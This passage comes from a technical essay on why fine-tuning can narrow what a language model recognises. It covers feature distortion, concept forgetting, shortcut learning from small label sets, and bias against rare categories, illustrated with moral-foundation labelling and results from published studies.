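Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better than the probe in-distribution and 7 points worse out-of-distribution. The probe did better on eight of the ten shifted sets. The other two were designed to match the original collection as closely as possible, which fits the theory. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for probes tuned the same way.

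The results varied widely between sets. The probe led by 18 to 24 points on three of the ten sets, and these three account for most of the average difference. It led by 3 to 6 points on the other five sets where it did better.

The quality of the starting features also mattered. With an older pretrained network whose features were worse, fine-tuning beat the probe on the new kinds of animals, 71% to 66%. Kumar and colleagues expected distortion to matter more as pretraining improved, because distorting better features does more harm.

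Their measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The out-of-distribution features moved less, as predicted, but only 11% less, whereas in the simple theory features in untrained directions do not move at all. In a deep network, training on almost any image changes the features of almost any other image to some extent. The features of unfamiliar images therefore change too, but no training example tests whether the change is an improvement.

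### Training the output layer first

If a bad starting output layer causes the damage, the obvious remedy is to train that layer first. In the example, this brings $v$ to 1. The model then makes no error on the tweet, so full fine-tuning changes nothing and the story keeps its correct score. Kumar and colleagues proved that this works in their simple network when the pretrained features are perfect. They couldn't prove the same for imperfect features, but in their experiments the two-stage method had the best average accuracy both in- and out-of-distribution. On the animal images, it moved the features about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

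Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to language. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, with a new output layer, on 13 text classification datasets. Using an approximation that treats training as a small adjustment around the starting weights, they derived the change in a text's features $h(x)$ as

$$h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i$$

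Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ is the starting output layer, and $\delta_i$ is the gap between the correct label for training text $x_i$ and the model's prediction. $\Theta(x, x_i)$ measures how strongly training on $x_i$ affects the features of $x$. Training the output layer first makes $\delta_i$ smaller, so the features tend to change less.

It also makes the output weights much larger. On RTE, a set of sentence pairs, their overall size grew from 0.8 to 31. When the output weights are large, a slight change in the features can change the answer. Large weights also make the model overconfident, though dividing the logits by a suitable constant mostly corrects this.

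LoRA doesn't avoid the problem. Tomihari and Sato showed that, in the simple linear model, LoRA changes the features in approximately the same way as full fine-tuning, up to a scaling factor. On RTE, LoRA with a new output layer moved the features by 10.6. Training that layer before applying LoRA reduced the distance to 4.6.

None of this work focused on the very small labelled sets at issue with moral categories. Kumar and colleagues' training sets held from about 20,000 to over a million images. In *FACT*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) consider image classifiers trained on small, carefully chosen samples. They warn that so few examples give a biased estimate of how the weights should change. They still train the output layer first and then all the weights, but add a third stage that fits a small classifier to the resulting features.

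### Training at two speeds

A newer result puts the two-stage remedy in doubt. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a task that needs a feature the pretrained network lacks. Twenty of the network's 21 features started out exactly right, and the last was tiny and pointed in a random direction. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples had to teach the network the missing feature without spoiling the others.

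To measure distortion, Boursier and Flammarion fitted a fresh output layer to the fine-tuned features and checked how well the network could still do the original task. Training the output layer first distorted the features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. The first stage adjusts the output weights of the 20 good features to make up for the missing one. When the network starts to learn the missing feature, those weights have to change back, and the good features shift with them. Test error was lowest after 160 passes through the data, before the network had properly learned the missing feature, and then rose. Even a feature whose direction still had a cosine similarity of about 99.7% with the original had changed enough to make predictions worse.

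Training at two speeds caused almost no distortion, though it takes many more passes through the data. Boursier and Flammarion set the learning rate at 0.01 for the output layer and 0.00001 for the features, so the output layer could readjust almost at once whenever the features changed. In the limit of their theory, a feature turns at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its size. The tiny unused feature therefore turns quickly towards the direction the task requires, while the established ones hardly move. A penalty on moving the features also worked well.

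In the example with the tweet and the story, the story's final score depends on the ratio of learning speeds. If $v$ learns ten times as fast as $b_1$, the constant quantity becomes $v^2 - 10b_1^2$, and the score ends at 0.97. With a ratio of a thousand, it ends above 0.999. When Kumar and colleagues tried a ratio of ten on the animal images, out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.4%, but it reached 82.6% when they trained the output layer first.

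The two sets of results are compatible if the tasks differ in how much the network must learn. A probe alone reached 96.5% on the familiar animals, so the pretrained features were already nearly sufficient. In Boursier and Flammarion's task, no output layer could make up for the missing feature. They also ran a version with a pretrained network instead of one set up by hand. In that version, the two-stage method distorted the features less than ordinary fine-tuning but more than training at two speeds. A language model that already labels moral foundations well from a prompt seems closer to the animal case.

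### Concept forgetting in image-text models

Feature distortion concerns the category being taught. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) examined what happens to all the other categories. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing the image's features with encoded category names, much as a language model can classify text from a prompt.

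Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the image features before and after fine-tuning, using a dataset that played no part in the fine-tuning. They defined concept forgetting as a drop in the probe's accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{LP}} = A_{\text{LP}}(\text{fine-tuned}) - A_{\text{LP}}(\text{pretrained})$$

They preferred a probe to CLIP's own answers because fine-tuning the image encoder can misalign it with the text encoder, even if the image features still separate the categories. This misalignment doesn't affect a newly trained probe. If the probe's accuracy drops, no linear output layer fitted to the same data recovers the earlier performance.

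They fine-tuned CLIP on ten tasks in turn and averaged the change over most of the other datasets. The table gives the average loss in percentage points for two methods. One starts with an output layer built from the encoded category names, and the other trains the output layer first.

| Fine-tuning task | Training images | Loss, layer from category names | Loss, layer trained first |
|---|---|---|---|
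| Car models | 8,144 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 50,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Textures | 1,880 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 19,600 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Traffic signs | 26,640 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| RESISC45 (aerial and satellite scenes) | 18,900 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| House numbers | 73,257 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
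| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 1.28 million | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Training the output layer first reduced the average loss over the ten tasks from 4.4 points to 2.6. It helped in every case but never eliminated the loss.

The number of training images doesn't explain the pattern. The model lost 3 points after fine-tuning on 1,880 textures and 11 after fine-tuning on 73,257 house numbers. The two digit-recognition tasks did the most damage, perhaps because pictures of digits have so little in common with cars, textures or landscapes. Larger models lost less. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a small version of CLIP lost 3.0 points on five other datasets, and the largest version lost 2.3. This trend alone doesn't show that the loss disappears in today's much larger models.

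Concept forgetting differs slightly from narrowing because the losses are in categories outside the new task. Still, features deteriorated even with the method that started from category names, which had a meaningful output layer from the beginning. Fine-tuning can therefore damage features even without a random output layer.

### Language models that keep their output layer

The theory applies most directly to classifiers such as Mformer, which need a new output layer on top of RoBERTa. But RoBERTa can't label moral foundations from an instruction, so there is no earlier performance to compare with Mformer's. GPT-4o-mini gives its labels as the ordinary tokens "1" and "0", so it keeps its existing output layer and has no random layer to cause a mismatch. If the existing layer is close to ideal, $\varphi$ is near zero and Kumar and colleagues' lower bound on the error disappears. Fine-tuning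 could still do harm, but their proof no longer shows that it must.

In Tomihari and Sato's formula, features change in proportion to $\delta_i$, the gap between the label and the prediction. In a model that already does the task well, large gaps come mostly from texts where the annotators disagree with it, which suggests that these texts would cause most of the change. Some of the labels on these texts correct the model's mistakes, and others reflect a different standard or a careless annotator.

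Suppose that in the earlier example $v$ starts at 1, so the model is right about both the tweet and the story, but the annotators score tweets generously and label this one 1.44. Training everything gives $v = b_1 = 1.2$, which makes a correct model worse by raising the story's score from 1 to 1.2. Training only the output weight (the probe) does more harm, raising the story's score to 1.44, while training only the features leaves it at 1. The probe, previously the safest method, is therefore the riskiest when the output layer is good and the labels are doubtful.

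Direct evidence on language models that answer in words comes from Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*. They taught small models from three families to label the sentiment of film reviews, then to label the topics of news stories, and checked what remained of the first skill. They split the loss on the old task into two parts:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\log p(y \mid x, S)}_{\text{confusion}} \; \underbrace{-\log p(S \mid x)}_{\text{leakage}}$$

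where $S$ is the set of old labels. Confusion is the difficulty of telling the old labels apart, and leakage is the loss of probability to other tokens.

Leakage increased in all 18 runs, but confusion decreased in 16 of them. In three Pythia-410M runs, the new task used different label words from the old one, and full accuracy on sentiment fell to zero because some other token always outranked the correct label. When Ruscio and colleagues compared only the two sentiment labels, accuracy was still 63%, 78% and 81%.

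Part of the cause was the optimiser, the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes. It keeps a running average of earlier slopes, computed when the weights were different. In all 13 runs that Ruscio and colleagues replayed step by step, the earlier slopes pushed probability away from the old labels overall, while the current slope pushed it back towards them.

So fine-tuning can make a language model stop giving an answer even when it has no new output layer, and even while it gets better at telling the old answers apart. But the test reviews came from the same source as the original training reviews, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models could still recognise sentiment in other kinds of text. Leakage can't explain most of GPT-4o-mini's losses on loyalty and sanctity, because rescaling the two digits' probabilities cancels the leakage except where scores saturated.

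## What a small labelled set leaves undecided

Besides side effects of training such as distorted features and lost probability, a fine-tuned model can fail on new text because the labels fit another rule as well as they fit the concept, and the model learned that rule. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many decision rules.

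Many different rules can fit a small labelled set perfectly. Suppose ten yes-or-no properties describe each text, such as whether it mentions a country or contains a hashtag. This gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible descriptions, and a rule assigns 1 or 0 to each, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules. Forty labelled texts, the number in Chen and colleagues' smallest training run, fix at most 40 of those assignments, which leaves at least $2^{984}$ rules that fit perfectly. The loss is equally low for all of them because it depends only on the scores for the training texts. If the prompt was the same in every example, one of these rules does not depend on the prompt at all. Which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some rules rather than others.

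### Six tweets and four rules

Here is an invented training set for loyalty:

- "Our troops never leave one of their own behind. So proud of them! #USA" (1)
- "He stood by his country when others ran. What a patriot! #respect" (1)
- "These veterans still look after everyone in their old unit. Heroes! #VeteransDay" (1)
- "The bus was forty minutes late again." (0)
- "My neighbour's cat has learned to open the fridge." (0)
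- "Coffee has gone up for the second time this year." (0)

The concept fits all six labels: a text counts if someone stands by their group or betrays it. Three other rules fit too. A model could learn the topic words and answer 1 to patriotic or military vocabulary. It could learn the style of the source and answer 1 to hashtags. Or it could learn a habit of the annotators, who in this example mark loyalty whenever the writer praises someone. The rules come apart on new texts, where bold marks a wrong answer:

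| New text | Concept | Topic words | Source style | Annotators' habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse keeper takes a bribe and leaves the lamp dark on the night his brother's boat is due. | 1 | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| A soldier sells his unit's position to the enemy. | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| My sister turned down a better job to keep the family shop open, and I admire her for it. | 1 | **0** | **0** | 1 |
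| The army museum's flag shop closes at five. | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Half-price tacos until nine! #TacoTuesday | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| What a kind nurse. She found my mother a blanket. | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

Real training data contain similar coincidences. In the pool that Chen and colleagues used, the loyalty label is nearly three times as common among tweets as among Reddit comments, so a text that looks like a tweet is more likely to have that label. Their 50-example run probably included only about nine texts with the loyalty label.

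Adding the tweet about the sister, with the label 1, would rule out the topic words and the hashtags, but not the annotators' habit. More labels from the same annotators will never rule it out, because those labels would reflect the same habit. A test set that the same people labelled won't reveal the problem either.

### Shortcuts in images and sentence pairs

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such failures under the term "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. A shortcut differs from overfitting, in which a rule fits the training data but fails even on held-back data from the same source.

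"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all predicted the label. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have learned this shortcut. Different networks can therefore learn different rules from the same pictures.

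Chen and colleagues' model, fine-tuned on 3,000 examples, probably did not just overfit by memorising them, yet it still did worse on loyalty and sanctity. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but so could distorted features or the annotators' looser standard.

Early evidence of shortcuts in language came from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). For SNLI, a large dataset based on photo captions, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of them, whereas always giving the most common label would be right 34% of the time. Words such as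 "nobody" and "never" were strong signs that a hypothesis contradicted its premise. Some of the crowdworkers' habits may have come from their instructions, which included an example that described dogs in a field as "animals outdoors".

Three of the best models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the examples that this classifier got right, but only 69% to 73% on the rest. So they relied on the clues but had also learned something beyond them. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues when language models, rather than crowdworkers, write the hypotheses.

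*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested a different shortcut, assuming that a premise implies any sentence made up of its words. In the MultiNLI training data, which cover several genres, 2,158 examples supported this assumption and 261 contradicted it. After training on MultiNLI, BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so fine-tuning had not led the model to use information it already had.

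Models fine-tuned on the same labels can learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI's own development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

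### Ten thousand labels from one source

BERT could not do the task from a prompt, so these results are not evidence of narrowing. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, started with models that could. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 SNLI examples and tested them on eleven other inference sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

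| Model | SNLI | Six challenging sets | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

The averages agree with the scores for the individual sets, but Stacey and colleagues' grouping exaggerates the drop on the challenging ones. They called a set challenging if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, so sets where fine-tuning did harm were more likely to qualify. Averaging over all eleven sets avoids this, and GPT-4o-mini then falls from 73.1% to 68.7% and Gemini from 77.9% to 72.9%.

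The prompted models saw three worked examples and reasoned step by step, while the fine-tuned models gave only a label. Some of the loss may also come from skipping the reasoning, especially on sets that require several steps.

This doesn't affect comparisons among the fine-tuned models. As the training set grew from 5,000 to 10,000 and then 20,000 examples, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SNLI rose from 92.2% to 92.5% and then 92.8%, but its average on the challenging sets stayed between 59.6% and 59.7%. On SciTail, a set based on science questions, its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.6% and then 69.7%. More labels from one source improved the model's fit to that source but did not bring the model closer to the general rule.

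Changing the source made a difference. After training on 10,000 MultiNLI examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 85.6% on SciTail, slightly above its prompted score of 84.6%. Its average on the challenging sets, however, was only 56.8%. A wider range of topics may rule out some shortcuts, but crowdworkers wrote the MultiNLI hypotheses by much the same procedure, so their habits may well remain. (Choosing harder SNLI examples raised the challenging average by only 1.5 points.)

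Gemini's score fell most on sentences that follow from the premise by implication, from 85.1% to 58.8%. SNLI's crowdworkers had to write sentences that were "definitely true", and Gemini may have learned this stricter standard. If so, it could still recognise an implication but would no longer label it as following from the premise.

### Moral labels on unlike situations

Moral categories may be especially hard to learn from examples because they group situations that have little in common on the surface. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, give two examples labelled as subverting authority: "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed." Language models learn meaning largely from the contexts in which words appear, and those contexts don't place these two sentences close together. Their similarity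 is pragmatic, meaning that it depends on social roles and expectations the words don't state. Liu and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model will therefore label a new situation correctly only if its training data included a similar one.

One study fine-tuned BERT on 7,500 texts from Social Chemistry and the Moral Integrity Corpus, and compared the results with sentiment classification. On the moral rules of thumb, training accuracy approached 100% within a few passes, but accuracy on held-out texts was clearly lower; the gap for sentiment was much smaller. The study then reduced each moral task to two classes and increased the training set from 1,000 texts to as many as 210,000. Accuracy on held-out texts rose steadily for sentiment, improved only slightly on the Moral Integrity Corpus and did not improve on Social Chemistry.

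The two-class tasks are a weak test of the argument. For Social Chemistry, one class was loyalty and the other combined the remaining four foundations. If loyalty is uncommon, always choosing the other class gives high accuracy and leaves little room to improve. Noisy labels would also limit accuracy on held-out texts, however many examples the model saw. Those texts came from the same collections as the training data, so the experiment does not test performance on new sources.

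Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples to write rules of thumb and moral judgements. For 91% to nearly 100% of test situations, the models gave higher probability to answers from similar training situations than to answers from dissimilar ones. This is some evidence that the models generalise by similarity, but a model with a good grasp of the concept would probably produce the same result.

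The gap between wording and moral meaning also can't be a fixed limit of language models, because the prompted GPT-4o-mini did very well on the psychologists' vignettes, which likewise describe very different situations under one label. The argument is more convincing as a claim about small training sets. If loyalty covers soldiers, cheerleaders and lighthouse keepers, nine positive examples will miss most kinds of case, and the labels can't show how the model should treat the missing ones.

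### Whether pretraining settles the rule

Pretraining may make up for what the labels leave out by giving a model a preference for meaningful rules over accidental ones. Warstadt and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, using labels that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Each test sentence had only one of these properties.

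"Learning Which Features Matter" compared RoBERTa-base, which had about 30 billion words of pretraining, with versions pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words. Most versions could learn either a grammatical rule or a superficial one when the labels fit only that rule. When the labels fit both, only RoBERTa-base followed the grammatical rule fairly regularly, and even it often followed the superficial one. Models seem to learn to detect a feature long before they learn to favour it when the labels leave the choice open.

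Warstadt and colleagues then added a few sentences that fit only the grammatical rule. The version pretrained on 1 billion words switched to that rule when such sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data. The versions pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. For one pair of rules, 10 sentences in 10,000 were enough for RoBERTa-base. So more pretraining reduces the number of informative examples a model needs. Today's far larger models may need very few, but a set of 40 tweets may contain none.

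The preference also depends on the concept. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two GPT-3 models, one of them trained to follow instructions, prompts with 16 ambiguous examples, such as positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. Both models strongly favoured sentiment over topic. But when the labels fit both toxicity and another property, such as the religion a comment mentioned, neither model had a clear preference. Examples in a prompt therefore also leave the intended rule undecided, though the prompt can state that rule. Stating it raised the instruction-trained model's agreement with the rule from 59% to 71%, averaged over the tasks other than sentiment, but barely helped the other model.

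A model can learn a preference that is meaningful but still wrong. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained models to judge which of two answers follows an instruction better. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on Python instructions reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history. But models trained this way often chose the wrong answer when the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for giving it. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models favoured answers that sounded like a person writing on the internet, which are usually also the answers that follow the instruction better.

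More varied examples can help even when the misleading cue is always present. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on abstract rules, where particular tokens always appeared in the same roles. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the roles were reversed, but those with larger vocabularies still applied the rule.

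A preference for the concept also helps only if the concept fits the labels. Suppose a seventh tweet says "Happy Fourth of July!" and a generous annotator labels it 1 for loyalty. A model that uses the concept gives that label a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30, while one that uses patriotic vocabulary gives it 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. If both give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the other six tweets, their average losses over all seven are 0.42 and 0.11. The shortcut now fits the labels better, so training can push a model towards it even if the model began with the right concept.

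An experiment could separate a failure of the labels from other causes of narrowing. Researchers would take a model that already recognises loyalty from a prompt and fine-tune it separately on two sets of equal size, with labels that careful annotators agree on. Loyalty would always coincide with patriotic vocabulary in one set but not in the other. Researchers would then test both models on texts like the family shop and the army museum, where the two rules give different answers. If the labels cause the narrowing, the model trained on the first set should miss loyalty without patriotism and see loyalty in patriotic texts that have none, while the other model should do neither. If pretraining determines which rule the model learns, both should do well. If both models get worse by the same amount, that would suggest another cause, such as distorted features. Repeating each run with different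 random seeds would show whether the same labels can still lead to different rules, as they did with BERT.

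## Why rare and subtle categories can suffer more

Shortcuts and distorted features can affect any category, but a category with few training examples has further problems. The examples may miss entire kinds of cases, the model may learn to prefer more common labels, and training may fit the category's features too closely to those few examples. These problems affect the scores differently, so the scores can help to tell them apart. Even a common category can be hard if it is subtle, meaning that few surface cues set it apart.

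### Cases the sample misses

Suppose a fifth of the texts in a collection involve loyalty, and a twentieth of those concern loyalty within a family. Family loyalty then makes up 1% of the collection. If researchers draw $n$ texts at random, the chance that none of them concerns family loyalty is

$$(1 - 0.01)^n$$

The chance that the subtype is absent is 0.67 for the 40 training texts in Chen and colleagues' smallest run, 0.09 for 240 texts, and practically zero for 2,400. A subtype ten times as rare would have a 0.09 chance of being absent from 2,400 texts. The formula assumes independent draws, but tweets about a hurricane or a protest tend to repeat the same few situations, so the real risk is probably higher. A larger sample won't help if the source contains no examples of family loyalty.

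One example is seldom enough to learn a category. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained BERT to label names in text after deleting all but a few of the training sentences that contained place names. BERT needed at least 25 such sentences to start learning the place-name label, and its score levelled off at around 100 sentences. On a harder dataset with labels such as DNA and protein, the minimum was almost 50. By comparison, a subtype that makes up 1% of the data would appear two or three times in 240 texts and about 24 times in 2,400.

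BERT had to learn these labels from scratch, whereas GPT-4o-mini could already recognise loyalty. If the training set has no examples of family loyalty, that does no harm by itself to a model like GPT-4o-mini. But if training moves the model towards a rule that excludes family loyalty, no example in the set will correct it.

Even when rare cases appear, the model may learn them late. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) tracked BERT's progress on MultiNLI and reported separate results for the few sentence pairs that resemble McCoy and colleagues' misleading ones. Average accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving after about 5 passes through the data, but accuracy on the rare pairs improved until about the tenth. Stopping when the average levels off is therefore too early for the rare cases. Chen and colleagues trained their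 models for one to three passes, although a much stronger starting model may need fewer.

### A bias towards common labels

A model also learns how common each label is. Let $\pi$ be the share of positive texts in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text $x$ is positive are

$$\frac{p(1 \mid x)}{p(0 \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid 1)}{p(x \mid 0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor measures how much more typical the text is of positives than of negatives, and the second depends only on how common positives are. Cross-entropy loss trains a model to take both into account, which is correct if the test data have the same share of positives as the training data.

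Now suppose the share changes to $\pi'$, while positive texts and negative texts each look the same as before. Only the second factor changes. Taking logarithms, the correct logit gap becomes

$$z_{\text{test}} = z_{\text{train}} + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If positives make up 10% of the training data and 50% of the test data, the correction is ln 1 − ln(1/9) = ln 9, or about 2.2. A text that the model scores at 0.25 has odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 3 to 1, so its corrected score is 0.75. The correction is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. Without it, the model misses every positive text that scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

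When a model must choose one of many categories, the equivalent step is to subtract the logarithm of each category's training frequency from its logit. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives this formula for test data in which all categories are equally common. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the method assumes the model's probabilities correctly reflect the training data. An overconfident model breaks that assumption. Suppose the right logit gap for a doubtful text is −1.5, but a model that has memorised 40 examples gives −6. Adding 2.2 would raise the right value to 0.7, which is a yes, but would raise the overconfident value only to −3.8, which is still a firm no.

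### Categories absent from the training set

For a category with no training examples, $\pi$ is zero and the formula asks for an infinite correction. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, tested whether a finite one would do. They took image classifiers that could already recognise a full set of categories, fine-tuned them on about half of the categories, and tested them on all of them. In most of the tests, the new images also had a different style, such as sketches instead of photographs. After fine-tuning, the researchers added the same constant to the logits of all the absent categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

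| Test images | Categories | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Constant from training data | Constant from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet art and sketches | Absent | 23.8 | 3.5 | 54.0 | 47.6 |
| | Trained | 23.5 | 81.3 | 60.1 | 73.6 |
| VTAB (eight varied datasets) | Absent | 57.4 | 39.1 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| | Trained | 59.3 | 86.4 | 47.1 | 75.6 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | Absent | 65.5 | 22.4 | 63.1 | 66.9 |
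| | Trained | 61.8 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 79.1 |

When the constant was chosen on the test data, which a real user couldn't do, accuracy on the absent categories rose above its original level on all three benchmarks. Mai and colleagues also estimated a constant from the training data alone, by treating some of the trained categories as absent and balancing the two groups. This worked about as well for the absent categories, but on VTAB it lowered accuracy on the trained ones to 47.1%, below its original level. A second estimation method recovered much less, reaching 30.5% on the ImageNet sets. A suitable constant therefore exists, but it is harder to find without examples of the absent categories.

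Fine-tuning did not damage the features of the absent categories. Mai and colleagues checked this with a classifier that ignores the output layer and assigns each image to the category whose average features are closest. Its accuracy on absent categories rose from 32.5% to 50.5% on the ImageNet sets and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home. The fine-tuned models could still distinguish the absent categories from one another, but they had lost the ability to recognise that an image belonged to one of them. Similarly, Ruscio and colleagues' language models assigned less probability to the old labels but could still distinguish between them.

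The reason seems to be that training affects all the absent categories in nearly the same way, since none has examples of its own. Each training image lowers their logits and moves their output weights in similar directions, so the differences between them stay largely intact. The features of images from these categories improve because they change in much the same way as those of similar training images. For example, if the model learns to handle pencil lines from sketches of dogs, its features for sketches of cats improve too.

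This may also explain why Mukhoti and colleagues found that features did deteriorate. They tested on different datasets from the ones they trained on, such as cars after training on house numbers, while the categories Mai and colleagues left out of training came from the same collections as those they included. When Mai and colleagues trained only on dogs or other animals and tested on objects such as televisions and trucks, the gains were smaller. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which are standard for language models, also did noticeable harm unless the learning rate was low.

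### Losses that a balanced loss doesn't prevent

If a bias towards common labels were the whole problem, correcting for label frequency during training would solve it. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, found that it didn't when they fine-tuned all the weights of CLIP's image encoder. They used two image collections with very uneven categories. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 categories with between 5 and 1,280 training images each, and Places-LT has 365 with between 5 and 4,980. Their loss for an image of category $j$ was

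$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(z_j + \log P(j))}{\sum_k \exp(z_k + \log P(k))}$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of training images in category $k$. Because the formula already includes these shares, the logits themselves don't have to favour common categories. At test time, the model uses the logits alone.

The next table compares accuracy on common categories (over 100 training images) and rare ones (under 20), in per cent:

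| What was trained | ImageNet-LT, common | ImageNet-LT, rare | Places-LT, common | Places-LT, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (CLIP with category names) | 69.2 | 67.7 | 38.3 | 45.9 |
| Output layer only | 77.6 | 68.0 | 49.1 | 48.2 |
| All weights | 82.2 | 53.8 | 51.6 | 36.2 |
| A small, arbitrary share of the weights | 80.9 | 72.2 | 51.3 | 51.1 |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on common categories by about 13 points on both ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, but lowered it on rare ones by 14 and 10 points respectively. Before fine-tuning, the rare categories were no harder for CLIP than the common ones, and on Places-LT they were easier. Shi, Wei and Li (2025), in *LIFT+*, reran the experiments after correcting mistakes in their code and got similar results, with accuracy on rare categories falling from 67.2% to 51.9% on ImageNet-LT and from 45.9% to 35.0% on Places-LT.

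Shi and colleagues' explanation starts from the features. Full fine-tuning pulls the few training images of a rare category into a tight cluster, but new images of that category stay scattered. This breaks the assumption behind the frequency correction, which is that a category's training images and test images look alike to the model. Their theorem describes the consequence. New images of the category now seem improbable, and the loss understates how badly the model is doing on the category. Training therefore does too little to raise the category's logits, and the model leans towards other categories. In the notation above, the correction is missing a term,

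$$\log \frac{p_{\text{train}}(x \mid j)}{p_{\text{test}}(x \mid j)}$$

which is zero when training and test images are distributed alike. Estimating it would require many more images of the category than the five or ten available. The theorem doesn't prove that full fine-tuning creates such a mismatch. The evidence for that is a comparison of how far training and test images lie from their category's average.

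Shi and colleagues also blame overfitting, but their results support this explanation less well. On the rare ImageNet-LT categories, the fully fine-tuned model was 20.7 points more accurate on training images than on test images. The model with only its output layer trained had an even wider gap, 24.5 points, yet it was about as accurate on test images as before fine-tuning, so a wide gap doesn't by itself mean that a model has lost what it knew.

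The 2025 results allow a rough comparison of the two causes. When Shi and colleagues trained only a small added module, accuracy on rare ImageNet-LT categories was 43.3% with the ordinary loss and 73.4% with the balanced one. The frequency bias therefore lowered accuracy by about 30 points, to well below CLIP's original 67.2%. Training few weights protected the rare categories only when combined with the balanced loss. With that loss, training all the weights instead of the small module lowered accuracy by about 21 points.

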